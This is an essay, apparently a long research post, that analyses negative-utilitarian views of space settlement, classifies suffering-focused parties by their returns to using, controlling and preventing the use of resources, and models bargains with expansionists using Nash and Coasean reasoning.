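Tomasik's 70 per cent is the chance that settlement makes things worse, and it carries no information about how much worse or better. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that settlement adds 1 unit of suffering and a 30 per cent chance that it removes 5. The expected change is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8,

a net reduction of 0.8 units. A negative utilitarian who agreed with Tomasik about the probability would then want settlement to go ahead. The break-even point comes when the good case removes about 2.3 times as much suffering as the bad case adds. In a rough calculation of his own, Tomasik scored a bad colonisation at −1 and a good one at +1, which gives −0.4, but that result depends on the two being equally large.

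Rescue missions probably can't make the good case five times as large as the bad one, since they can remove only suffering that already exists, and if the energy argument is right, settlers could create far more than that. Keeping out much crueller settlers could make it that large. But Tomasik believes the worst futures could be orders of magnitude worse than the typical bad one. If one of the 70 percentage points represents a future that adds 100 units of suffering, the expected change becomes 0.69 + 1 − 1.5, an increase of 0.19. The chance that settlement does harm is still 70 per cent, but an outcome with a 1 per cent probability has turned an expected decrease in suffering into an expected increase.

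One argument for keeping humanity going despite this uncertainty is that better-informed people could later decide whether to expand. Tomasik objects that this assumes they would choose well. He expects that most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of them miserable. DiGiovanni adds that once expansion was under way, later generations who changed their minds would be much less able to stop it.

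### Deliberate good and accidental harm

Optimists mainly argue that people deliberately seek good outcomes and hardly ever seek the worst ones. Gottlieb doubts that factory farming, the usual example, exists because anyone enjoys the suffering of chickens. People want cheap meat that tastes good, and the cheapest way to produce it happens to be terrible for the animals. Meat grown from cells would give people what they want without raising chickens, and settlers may have to perfect it anyway, since keeping livestock in a space colony is impractical. If most suffering is a by-product of this kind, better technology could bring s close to zero while h kept rising.

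Some people hope to go further and abolish suffering by building minds that run on "gradients of bliss", in which a setback feels less wonderful than a success but never bad. Nobody knows whether this can work. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* collects speculative answers to why animals need pain as well as pleasure, and its author says he remains very confused. He also doubts that our robot descendants would care enough about others to build such minds even if they could.

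Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the fullest case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They argue that our descendants will probably have values we would endorse on reflection, along with the technology to act on them, so preventing human extinction makes the future better in expectation. They think people with suffering-focused views should find this more plausible than they might expect, because humans may displace worse settlers and relieve suffering that already exists. In one step of their estimate, they assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to aims directly opposed to them.

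DiGiovanni accepts the other steps of that estimate for the sake of argument but thinks 10 to 1 is the highest ratio anyone could justify, and at that ratio the conclusion reverses for someone with a suffering-focused view. He argues that the people who spread furthest will tend to be those who want more life to exist. They may multiply an alien species in the sincere belief that they are helping it, and increase extreme suffering as a result. Whether that counts as altruism depends on one's moral view, so the dispute is partly about values. The part that is about forecasting has very little evidence behind it, because humanity is the only example of a species that might settle space. The conclusion reverses somewhere between 10 to 1 and 40 to 1.

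DiGiovanni also questions whether good intentions will lead to good results. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming came later. Artificial minds are stranger to us than chickens are, so he expects people to care about them even less at first. He uses wildlife to show how a small chance can matter. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wild suffering, as much as humans could remove by ending all of it on this planet. The calculation is correct, but anyone who accepts it should give equal weight to a one-in-a-million chance that humans will relieve suffering on the scale of a million Earths. DiGiovanni's argument therefore depends on his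 view that humans are more likely to spread wildlife than to do this.

Good outcomes may also be harder to achieve than bad ones. Many people think a valuable future must combine friendship, knowledge, freedom and much else, and that losing one of these spoils the rest, whereas suffering alone can make a future very bad. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who judges a world of intense mindless pleasure good but not very good, and a world of intense physical pain vastly worse than nothing. Gloor guesses that near-ideal futures are about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which people settle space but end up with far less happiness. He adds that futures of almost unrelieved misery are also very rare, and that most futures with a great deal of suffering would contain some happiness.

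DiGiovanni argues against trying to bring about extinction, partly because such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and partly because people with different values have good reason to cooperate.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Good intentions will matter little if the people who have them are too slow to settle space before others do. Carl Shulman, who has written widely about the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and produce little or negative welfare. The Locusts seem bound to win, since they spend no time building anything except more probes.

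Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating good lives. Their probes need only carry an extra instruction to do so, which might take up a billionth of the storage space and slow the journey by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance differences such as meteorite impacts would matter far more. If reachable space were endless, even this lag would eventually let the Locusts enclose them, but the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far either can travel. Probes could also check their instructions against spare copies, so their goals would mutate much less than genes do.

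The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first, though he thought it demanded a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a person who has it. Another reader wondered whether the probes might suffer, feeling something like starvation as they ran out of fuel. Shulman replied that a probe consists mostly of fuel, propulsion and shielding, with little room for computation compared with what settlers could build afterwards.

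This is very good news for a total utilitarian, because an even split with the Locusts would leave half the reachable universe for good lives. It is more mixed for someone with a suffering-focused view. If a probe can carry an instruction to create happy lives with almost no competitive disadvantage, it can also carry a rule against creating suffering. But it can just as easily carry an instruction to seed planets with wildlife, or to do something worse, and competition won't eliminate those probes either. The argument removes one reason to think that values will stop mattering, but it doesn't settle whose values the probes will carry.

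### Do pain and pleasure cost the same energy?

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asks what happens if a civilisation sets out to make as much pleasure, or as much pain, as physics allows. He calls the computing hardware that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy *hedonium*, and the hardware that yields the most pain *dolorium*. Either would be so much denser in experience than animal life that even a modest amount would outweigh everything else. The net pleasure in a settled galaxy would then be roughly the amount of hedonium times its pleasure per joule (H), minus the amount of dolorium times its pain per joule (D).

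Shulman's default assumption is that H = D. For us, the pain of a deadly injury may be greater than the pleasure of sex, but he attributes this to natural selection, since an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once. Engineers trying to maximise either feeling would have no reason to copy this imbalance. If he is right, quite weak benevolence is enough for a good future by ordinary utilitarian standards. A civilisation that used 1 per cent of its energy for hedonium and 0.1 per cent for dolorium would produce ten units of pleasure for each unit of pain, so expansion would have a positive return for anyone whose N was below 10.

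Gwern objected in the comments that pleasure is hard to induce in a brain, whereas horrific pain requires only stimulating the right nerves, and that far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman took these to be facts about evolved bodies, in which a single nerve can detect damage but good things are harder to identify, and thought an artificial mind need not have the same wiring. Another commenter suggested that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium would rise together, because rivals can gain from threatening to create dolorium only if somebody powerful cares about pleasure and pain.

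Knutsson's more basic objection is that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares the question to asking whether "fearons" of fear take more energy to produce than "pridons" of pride. Until someone defines the units, the two can't be compared, and a definition that made them equal might not be the one that matters morally. He also points out that H = D concerns only the energy needed to run the hardware. Dolorium might still be easier, or take fewer resources, to design and build. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* goes further and considers views on which the best possible experience is one free of any need. On such views, which resemble Gloor's tranquilism, hedonium could never match dolorium.

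Shulman separates all this from the question of how much weight suffering deserves, though he suspects that people would give it less extra weight if they had experienced pleasures as intense as the worst pains. He has also suggested that settlers who enjoyed simulations containing some misery could make up for it by creating a little hedonium, as people buy carbon offsets for a flight. The amount needed depends on N, but even at N = 1,000 it might take few resources if hedonium is as efficient as Shulman supposes. A negative utilitarian would not accept any amount of hedonium as an offset, and would ask the settlers to change the simulation.

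## How should a party that gains when others leave resources unused be classified?

A negative utilitarian who asks settlers to change a cruel simulation cares about what happens in a galaxy she doesn't own, and she may have no plans for one of her own. The usual value curves can't describe her because they have no input for what other people do with the resources she doesn't control. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an agent's value function gives the best outcome the agent could bring about with the quantity of resources it controls. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, similarly sorts moral views by how the maximum achievable value grows with the resources under civilisation's control.

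The best a negative utilitarian can do with any number of galaxies is leave them empty, apart from any she uses to relieve suffering elsewhere. Her utility curve is therefore flat at zero, like that of someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies. In a negotiation, though, the indifferent person would give up every galaxy for a small favour, whereas the negative utilitarian would want to know who would get them and what they planned to do there.

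Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale of value, which sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, also does not work for a negative utilitarian if humanity relieves no suffering that would otherwise exist. She would then think no future is better than extinction, so she could not score the best feasible future above it.

### Use, control and prevention

A formula that fits her adds up the suffering caused by everyone who uses resources and puts a minus sign in front:

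V = −(d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + … + dₙrₙ)

Here rᵢ is the number of galaxies that user i uses, and dᵢ is that user's suffering density, or suffering per galaxy. The party being classified may be one of the users. An empty galaxy adds nothing to the sum, whoever owns it. People who give happiness some weight can replace each density with N × s − h, where N is their exchange rate and s and h are the suffering and happiness per galaxy. The rest of the analysis applies to them wherever this value is positive.

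Suppose R galaxies are within reach. A suffering-focused party controls c of them and uses u of those, with a suffering density of d₀. An expansionist party uses all the others, with a density of d. Then

V = −d₀u − d(R − c).

If the suffering-focused party uses one more of its own galaxies, u rises by one and V changes by −d₀, which is the party's return to use. This return is zero if the party's projects involve no suffering and negative if they involve some.

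If the party instead gains control of one more galaxy and leaves it empty, c rises by one and V rises by d, the suffering density of whoever would otherwise have used the galaxy. This increase in V is the party's return to control. It does not depend on c, so it is the same for the billionth galaxy as for the first. If the party takes a galaxy from the expansionists and settles it, V changes by d − d₀, which is positive if its settlers would suffer less than the expansionists' settlers.

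The party can also spend money, research or influence on lowering d while letting the expansionists keep their galaxies. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a company that trains its robots with an algorithm that is very effective but makes them suffer. Campaigners demand a ban, and after a long fight the legislature allows the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company loses the uses it can most easily do without. A stricter rule would stop the uses it values most, so campaigners would meet more resistance for each robot they spared.

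Spending on prevention therefore has diminishing returns. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* explains that returns generally diminish because an agent does its best projects first. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a million settled galaxies.

| Safeguard | Cost | Suffering density | Suffering averted | Averted per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace painful algorithms where a painless one works as well | 1 | 10 → 4 | 6 million | 6 million |
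| Replace them where the painless one is slightly worse | 10 | 4 → 1 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Replace them where settlers rely on them most | 100 | 1 → 0.5 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

The same party can thus have zero or negative returns from using resources, constant positive returns from controlling them, and positive but diminishing returns from prevention. A single curve describing its attitude to resources would capture only one of these.

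### A million empty galaxies

Suppose two million galaxies are in dispute, and the expansionists would fill any that they got.

| | Density 10 | Density 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering if expansionists use all two million | 20 million | 2 million |
| Suffering if the other party keeps one million empty | 10 million | 1 million |
| Suffering averted by keeping them empty | 10 million | 1 million |

If each settled galaxy would contain 10 units of suffering, keeping a million galaxies empty averts 10 million units, and keeping the other million empty would avert 10 million more. People who would be content with a common-sense utopia get about nine tenths of everything they could want from their first galaxy, but a negative utilitarian is never nearly satisfied while someone is still settling galaxies.

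Safeguards that cut the density to 1 make the empty galaxies worth a tenth as much to her. If she held no galaxies, the safeguards would avert 18 million units of suffering, while keeping half the galaxies empty at the old density would avert 10 million. If she already held a million galaxies empty, the safeguards would avert only 9 million, because they would apply to half as many settlements. Together, the two would avert 19 million of the 20 million units, so someone who offered her both could not claim to be offering 28 million units of relief.

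The return to controlling a galaxy depends on what would otherwise have happened to it, so it can fall to zero. Holding a galaxy that nobody would ever use is worth nothing. If there is one chance in four that somebody would use it at a density of 10, holding it is worth 2.5. The return also depends on what others want. If the only other people in the universe wanted a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, a negative utilitarian who kept them out of the Andromeda galaxy would avert no suffering. The same is true if Andromeda would otherwise go to another suffering-focused party that planned to leave it empty.

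If some galaxies would go to cruel settlers and others to kind ones, the party would want to take the cruel settlers' galaxies first. Its return from controlling each additional galaxy would then decline because the remaining settlers would be kinder, even though the party would care about each unit of suffering as much as before.

A suffering-focused party can even gain when a galaxy passes from one other user to another. Ajantaival (2022) describes this in terms of waves of colonisation. On minimalist views, it is better for resources to go to the wave that would cause less suffering with them. A negative utilitarian gains 9 when a galaxy moves from settlers with a suffering density of 10 to settlers with a density of 1, although neither group leaves it empty.

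This makes it important to distinguish controlling a galaxy from persuading one group to stay away from it. Suppose humans settling a galaxy would cause 10 units of suffering, and aliens would cause 30 if they found it unoccupied. A party that could keep everyone out would prevent 10 units, but one that could only persuade the humans to stay away would increase suffering by 20. Ajantaival cites uncertainty about aliens, including whether they would cause more suffering than our descendants, as a reason not to conclude too soon that human extinction would be better than human settlement.

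### Are negative utilitarians easily satisfied?

Tomasik pictures compromise between value systems as a market in which individuals gain utility by using resources to produce what they value. Some participants need few resources. An egoist may be content with one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten for backup, and someone who just wants humanity to survive also needs very little. Tomasik puts negative utilitarians in the same group. He writes that they would want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering but "don't need vast amounts", because they are not trying to fill the cosmos with anything in particular.

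Negative utilitarians could make only limited use of resources themselves. Research has diminishing returns, so beyond some point more computers would add little, or would do harm if the computation itself involved suffering. But they would want to control more resources than they could use, because other people's use of the rest may cause suffering. Suppose a treaty gives a negative utilitarian one of two million galaxies, full of computers, and gives expansionists the other 1,999,999. An egoist with room for her immortal copy would have nearly everything she asked for. The negative utilitarian would still face 19,999,990 of a possible 20 million units of suffering, unless her research changed someone else's behavior.

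If it did, a small research budget could have a large effect. Safeguards designed in that one galaxy and adopted in all the others would cut the total to about 2 million. Tomasik's description of the party's needs would then seem much more accurate. But almost all of the gain would depend on the expansionists agreeing to use the safeguards in galaxies she did not own, so the computers are only a small part of what she needs from a treaty.

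Another passage in Tomasik's essay fits the return to control better. He compares suffering subroutines to pollution and suggests that negative utilitarians could compensate other parties for running slightly less efficient algorithms without suffering. In exchange, they would give up stars and planets that they otherwise would have had some chance of controlling. Someone who only wanted a modest computer would readily give up those stars, but a negative utilitarian would first have to ask how much suffering the new owners would create there.

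### Attitude to risk

Tomasik calls the easily satisfied participants risk-averse and thinks this makes them especially keen to compromise. An egoist with a small chance of winning the whole reachable universe would gladly trade that chance for the near certainty of one immortal copy, much as people buy insurance. Risk-neutral participants value a probability p of winning everything the same as a guaranteed fraction p of it.

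A negative utilitarian should be classified as risk-neutral when bargaining over control of resources. Suppose she has a 1 per cent chance of winning all two million galaxies, which expansionists would otherwise settle, causing 10 units of suffering per galaxy. Her expected reduction in suffering is 1 per cent of 20 million units, or 200,000, the same as she would get from keeping 20,000 galaxies empty for certain. An egoist with the same odds might trade them for a single guaranteed planet. Anyone who classified her with the egoist would therefore badly underestimate what she would give up by accepting a small share.

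Tomasik's main example supports this, although he interprets it differently. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. The sides are evenly matched, so if they fight, each can expect 50 points out of 100. In Tomasik's compromise, the welfarists eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. Each side then scores 60. Tomasik says that both sides had diminishing returns. On his own numbers, however, the welfarists' score is proportional to the share of animals removed, 60 points for 60 per cent, so only the ecologists' returns diminish.

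Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain, but this ranking does not determine how the party should choose between gambles. The simplest way to extend it is to minimise expected suffering, which makes the party risk-neutral. Someone could instead hold that the world's badness rises faster or more slowly than total suffering. The table shows how three people would compare keeping half of the two million galaxies empty for certain with a coin toss that keeps either all or none of them empty. It measures suffering, x, in millions of units, and lower figures are better.

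| Badness of x | Half kept empty (x = 10) | Coin toss (x = 0 or 20) | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| x² | 100 | 200 | Half for certain |
| x/(x + 1) | 0.91 | 0.48 | Coin toss |

The person who squares the total is risk-averse. For her, keeping the first million galaxies empty reduces the badness from 400 to 100, and keeping the second million empty removes only the remaining 100. She therefore has diminishing returns to control, as Tomasik's grouping would suggest, though she would still want a great many galaxies. She also has to accept that one person's agony is worse if there is more suffering in galaxies that person will never hear of.

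For someone who thinks badness has a limit, keeping half the galaxies empty barely helps, because the remaining suffering is already close to the limit. Nearly all of the value comes from emptying the other half, so she resembles the agents who would rather gamble for everything than share. Moorhouse and MacAskill find limits on badness implausible partly because of their implications for gambles. If a view subtracts bads from goods before applying its limits, someone in an already terrible world could favour a coin toss between adding any amount of further misery and adding enough good to cancel the existing badness. Counting suffering in proportion to its amount avoids both problems. It also fits the ordinary thought that averting a million units of agony matters just as much however much agony remains.

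### Don't all impartial views care what others do?

The distinction between use and control may seem to apply to every impartial moral view. A total utilitarian, for example, values happiness equally in her own galaxies and in other people's.

The objection is correct but incomplete. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows when a curve based on a party's own resources fails. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", a made-up name for something that everyone values regardless of who makes it. A curve whose only input is the owner's resources describes her interest in the simulations very well but cannot describe her interest in consensium, since she also benefits from what the other 999,999 owners make. Suffering has the same structure with the sign reversed,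 because someone who wants less of it benefits no matter who prevents it.

The curve leaves out more of some parties' interests than of others'. In the next table, a total utilitarian would settle a galaxy and produce 1,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, while a negative utilitarian would leave it empty. The entries show how much each gains by controlling the galaxy, depending on who would control it otherwise.

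| Who would otherwise have the galaxy | Total utilitarian's gain | Negative utilitarian's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 999 | 0 |
| Settlers producing 200 units of happiness and 10 of suffering | 809 | 10 |
| Another total utilitarian | 0 | 1 |

The total utilitarian gains most from controlling a galaxy when nobody else would use it. The negative utilitarian gains nothing in that case, because her only reason to want the galaxy is to prevent what others would do with it. The total utilitarian's gain is what she could achieve there minus the value of what others would have done. If they would make much poorer use of the galaxy than she would, a curve based on her own resources is a good approximation of her interests. The same curve would show the negative utilitarian as having no interest in the galaxy, because it leaves out other people's plans.

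The total utilitarian also has to settle the galaxy to benefit from it. If she took it from the settlers in the middle row and left it empty, she would lose the 190 units of net happiness they would have produced. She could gain by keeping a galaxy empty if the alternative were settlers whose lives were worse than nothing, but she would gain even more by settling it well. Her returns to use and control therefore ordinarily have the same sign, whereas the negative utilitarian's return to control is positive even when the return to use is negative.

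A minimalist and someone who thinks good can outweigh suffering both care what others do with a galaxy, but they may also disagree about which of several other users should have it. Ajantaival describes a choice between human expansion and expansion by an alien civilisation that would create astronomically more suffering but also vastly more of whatever counts as good. The minimalist should prefer the humans, while the other should prefer the aliens if the good exceeds the suffering by a large enough margin.

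### What a classification should record

Economists have met the same problem in auction theory, where the simplest models give every losing bidder a fixed payoff, usually zero. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, by Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, studies sales in which a party that doesn't get the object suffers a loss that depends on who does. For example, a country that fails to buy a warhead still cares a great deal which of its neighbours succeeds, and a seller who knows this may be able to exploit it. *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (1999), by the same economists, describes each buyer by a list of payoffs, with one entry for each buyer who might get the object and one for the case in which the seller keeps it.

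A negative utilitarian could make such a list for any galaxy. If an empty galaxy counts as 0, the entry for each possible user is minus that user's suffering density. The entries might be −1 for careful expansionists, −10 for careless ones and −30 for aliens. Her return to control is the difference between two entries, so the galaxy has no definite value to her until we specify who would have it otherwise.

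If a classification has only one entry per party, it should record the return to controlling resources, because a negotiation over galaxies decides who will control them. For a negative utilitarian facing expansionists who would use everything, this return is linear, with a slope equal to the suffering the expansionists would create per unit of resources. This groups her with the total utilitarian rather than with the egoist who wants one immortal copy. A second column should record her return to using resources, since a zero or negative entry shows the other parties that she has no projects that need the space. A third should record her return to preventing suffering, because the first safeguards may be worth more to her than thousands of empty galaxies.

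The entry for control also needs a date, because its slope depends on how the expansionists would behave and changes whenever they adopt or drop a safeguard. If they reduced their suffering density almost to zero and kept it there, the negative utilitarian would gain very little from controlling another galaxy, and Tomasik would be right to count her among the easily satisfied.

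## Where do the gains from a bargain come from?

Suppose a negative utilitarian, who would leave every reachable galaxy empty, competes with a group of expansionists, who would settle them all. The winner takes every galaxy, and she has a 10 per cent chance of winning. *Output* is whatever the expansionists value. On the scale used here, output and suffering each equal 1 if the expansionists settle every galaxy as they please, and 0 if every galaxy stays empty.

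Without an agreement, expected output and expected suffering are both 0.9. Dividing the galaxies 90 to 10 would guarantee those amounts, but neither side would gain, because both are risk-neutral. No other division helps, because moving a galaxy from one side to the other changes output and suffering by the same amount. The expansionists would refuse less than 90 per cent, and she would refuse to give them more. Tomasik makes the same point about two factions, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. If the paperclip faction is twice as powerful, it values a guaranteed two thirds of everything as much as a two-thirds chance of everything.

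Two sides usually have reason to settle because fighting harms both. In one of Tomasik's examples, two evenly matched bull seals would do better to split a harem of 100 cows than to risk injury. This reason is weaker here, because only the expansionists mind losing galaxies. Suppose the contest would permanently ruin 5 per cent of the galaxies. Expected output and expected suffering would both fall to 0.855, so there would still be no division that both sides prefer to fighting. The negative utilitarian benefits from avoiding the contest only if the contest itself would cause suffering. If it would add 0.03, she expects 0.885 without an agreement, and any division that gives the expansionists between 85.5 and 88.5 per cent of the galaxies would be better for both sides than fighting.

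Gains can also come from insurance. If the expansionists value output by its square root, a 90 per cent chance of getting all the galaxies is worth 0.9 to them, the same as a guaranteed 81 per cent. Both sides then prefer any division that gives the expansionists between 81 and 90 per cent to the contest. Tomasik notes that only one side needs to be risk-averse. An insurance company doesn't mind the risk of paying for one customer's house, but the customer does, so both benefit from the policy.

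### Safeguards and the Nash solution

The expansionists may also be able to settle galaxies more carefully. Suppose basic safeguards would remove 90 per cent of the suffering and reduce output by 2 per cent. Strict safeguards would remove a further 9 per cent of the suffering and reduce output by another 3 per cent, and complete safeguards would remove the last 1 per cent and reduce output by another 15 per cent. The table shows each side's gain from the default of 0.9 output and 0.9 suffering.

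| | Output | Suffering | Expansionists' gain | Negative utilitarian's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | Refused |
| Basic | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.064 |
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.0445 |
| Complete | 0.80 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.90 | Refused |

Both sides prefer basic or strict safeguards to the contest, but they disagree about which is better. Tomasik points out that any agreement in the acceptable range could hold, because a side would wreck the deal by insisting on more and only hurt itself by settling for less. The best-known way to choose among these agreements is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the default.

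The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the rule favours agreements that benefit both sides. The choice of units doesn't affect which agreement wins. If the negative utilitarian measured suffering in units a thousand times smaller, every product in the table would be a thousand times larger and the same agreement would win. The rule therefore works without specifying how much happiness equals a unit of suffering, which was Ord's difficulty with exchange rates.

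Here basic safeguards give the largest product of the two sides' gains. Removing one more hundredth of the suffering would raise the negative utilitarian's gain by just over 1 per cent and lower the expansionists' gain by about 4 per cent, so the product would fall. It would also fall if one hundredth less were removed, because her gain would drop by about 1 per cent and theirs would rise by only 0.3 per cent.

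She values this agreement as much as a 90 per cent chance of winning the contest, and they value it as much as a 98 per cent chance. Leaving 1 per cent of the galaxies empty reduces both suffering and output by 1 per cent, whereas devoting 1 per cent of output to basic safeguards reduces suffering by 45 per cent. Two risk-neutral sides can both gain whenever some safeguard reduces suffering by a larger percentage than it reduces output.

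Tomasik's paperclip and staple factions can gain in a similar way if someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. The staple faction wouldn't bother with the design unless it got something in return. Suppose resources spent on these staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent only on paperclips. The Nash solution then gives the staple faction half of all resources, up from an expected third, and the paperclip faction ends up with three quarters of the maximum number of paperclips, up from an expected two thirds.

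A negative utilitarian is easier to accommodate than either of these factions, because she only wants suffering to be absent. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, and improving it takes few resources, a minority who do care could bargain for a considerable improvement.

### Why bargaining power matters so much

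If the negative utilitarian has only a 1 per cent chance of winning, the default is 0.99 for both output and suffering. The safeguards reduce output by as little as before, but the expansionists would refuse to use even the basic ones everywhere, because that would lower output to 0.98, below the default. They would give up at most 1 per cent of output, which is enough to put basic safeguards in half the galaxies and remove 45 per cent of the suffering. The negative utilitarian would accept any cut in suffering above 1 per cent.

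If c is the cut in suffering, the expansionists gain 0.01 − c/45 and she gains c − 0.01. The product of the two gains is largest at c = 0.23, halfway between the two limits. The settlers would therefore use basic safeguards in about a quarter of the galaxies, which would remove 23 per cent of the suffering and reduce output by about 0.5 per cent.

Expansionists compare the 2 per cent loss with the 1 per cent of output they would expect to lose by refusing. They don't compare it with 90 per cent of all the suffering in the reachable universe, though it seems trivial beside that.

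| Her chance of winning | Suffering removed | Cost in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 90% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 2% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 30% | 99% | 5% |

Below about 4 per cent, each additional percentage point of power removes another 23 per cent of the suffering. Between 4 and 24 per cent, additional power doesn't change the agreement, because basic safeguards already cover every galaxy and the strict ones still require too many resources. A small suffering-focused movement therefore has much more to gain from growing than a medium-sized one.

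Tomasik would be wary of settling too early because he thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, though small, could grow a great deal. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. A start-up that waits can also lose value. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued the company at less than that. Suppose a movement with a 1 per cent chance of winning is equally likely to grow to 4 per cent or to disappear. If it waits, it will remove 45 per cent of the suffering on average, compared with 23 per cent if it settles now.

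The expansionists' wants may also change. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who bargain today might get most of what they want from ordinary goods, of which they soon have enough. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be satisfied only in proportion to the resources they get, so satisfying them would take far more resources.

Tomasik accepts that such compromises are weighted by power, though "we may not like this fact". A negative utilitarian can count every suffering being equally, but the number the agreement protects depends on how likely she was to win without it.

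### Ecologists and animal welfarists

In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists can each expect 50 points out of 100 from fighting and 60 from compromise, and they gain for the same reason. The ecologists may value the diversity of species more than the number of organisms. Some might be satisfied with lifelike robots that stop feeling anything when a predator eats them, or with simulations that leave out the suffering. The welfarists can therefore remove a lot of suffering without taking away much that the ecologists value.

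To show this, Tomasik supposes that when the welfarists score x, the ecologists can score up to 100 − x²/100. The welfarists' first 10 points lower the ecologists' maximum score by only 1 point, but going from 90 to 100 lowers it by 19. With even odds, the Nash solution is about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists, close to his rough figure of 60 each.

If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, the default is 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and the product to maximise is

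(x − 20) × (20 − x²/100).

Tomasik tabulates this at two-point intervals and finds the largest product at about (34, 88). Solving 3x² − 40x − 2000 = 0 gives the exact maximum, with 33.3 for the welfarists and 88.9 for the ecologists. The weaker side gains 13.3 points and the stronger side 8.9. The welfarists start at the end of the curve where a concession raises their score a lot and lowers the ecologists' score only a little.

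### Suffering as pollution

Tomasik's comparison of suffering subroutines to pollution draws on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. A factory that dirties a river harms people who have no part in its business. Coase argued that the factory and the people downstream can settle this themselves if they can bargain easily. If the factory has the right to pollute, the people downstream can pay it to install a filter. If they have the right to clean water, the factory must either install a filter or pay them to accept the pollution. Under either rule, the factory installs a filter when the filter costs less than the damage.

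In Tomasik's version, the negative utilitarian gives up galaxies in exchange for safeguards. Suppose the expansionists already hold 90 per cent of the galaxies and the negative utilitarian holds 10 per cent. Basic safeguards throughout the expansionists' share would lower their output from 0.9 to 0.882. The negative utilitarian could make up for this by handing over a little under 2 per cent of all the galaxies, to be settled with the same safeguards. The expansionists' output would then be 0.9 again, and suffering would fall from 0.9 to about 0.09.

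On those terms she gets the whole benefit, and the expansionists have no reason to prefer the deal to the division they already have. She still holds about 8 per cent of the galaxies, but they are worth little to her now that any settlers would be careful. Giving them up would add 0.008 of suffering and 0.08 of output. Under the Nash solution she hands them all over, which again gives an output of 0.98 and suffering of 0.1.

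Coase's best-known conclusion is that, under suitable conditions, the amount of pollution is the same whoever holds the rights. These conditions include that both sides have something like money to pay with, and that being richer or poorer doesn't change how much they care about the pollution. In this bargain, the amount of suffering depends on who starts with which rights. If the expansionists had an undisputed right to settle as they pleased, the negative utilitarian would have no galaxies to offer and suffering would be 1. If she could veto all settlement, they would have nothing to offer her unless they could relieve suffering elsewhere, since an empty universe already contains none. She would then allow settlement only with complete safeguards.

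### Which default?

In *Gains from trade*, a post on LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong argues that the default most clearly distinguishes a threat from an offer. A credible threat makes the status quo worse for its recipient, while a credible offer makes it better. In a simple trade, the default is obviously that both people go home with the goods they brought. Armstrong assumes that harder cases also have a default, but leaves open how to find it.

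In the contest between the expansionists and the negative utilitarian, suppose again that she has a 10 per cent chance of winning, but that custom would make the settlers use basic safeguards even without an agreement. The default is then an output of 0.882 and suffering of 0.09, and the Nash solution moves to strict safeguards. She gains only 0.08 from the agreement, compared with 0.8 without the custom, because she no longer has to bargain for basic safeguards. But suffering ends up lower, at 0.01 instead of 0.1.

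The expansionists end up with 0.95 in this case, compared with 0.98 if she believes they would have been careless, so they have a reason to hide their good intentions. Negotiators often try to shift the default in this way. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes one who says he would like to be reasonable but his president is crazy, so the other side had better give him something. He is asking the other side to accept a worse default, though he isn't threatening anyone himself. The same post imagines two people who will both die unless they trade food for water, and asks whether "both dying" can be the default when neither would ever let it happen.

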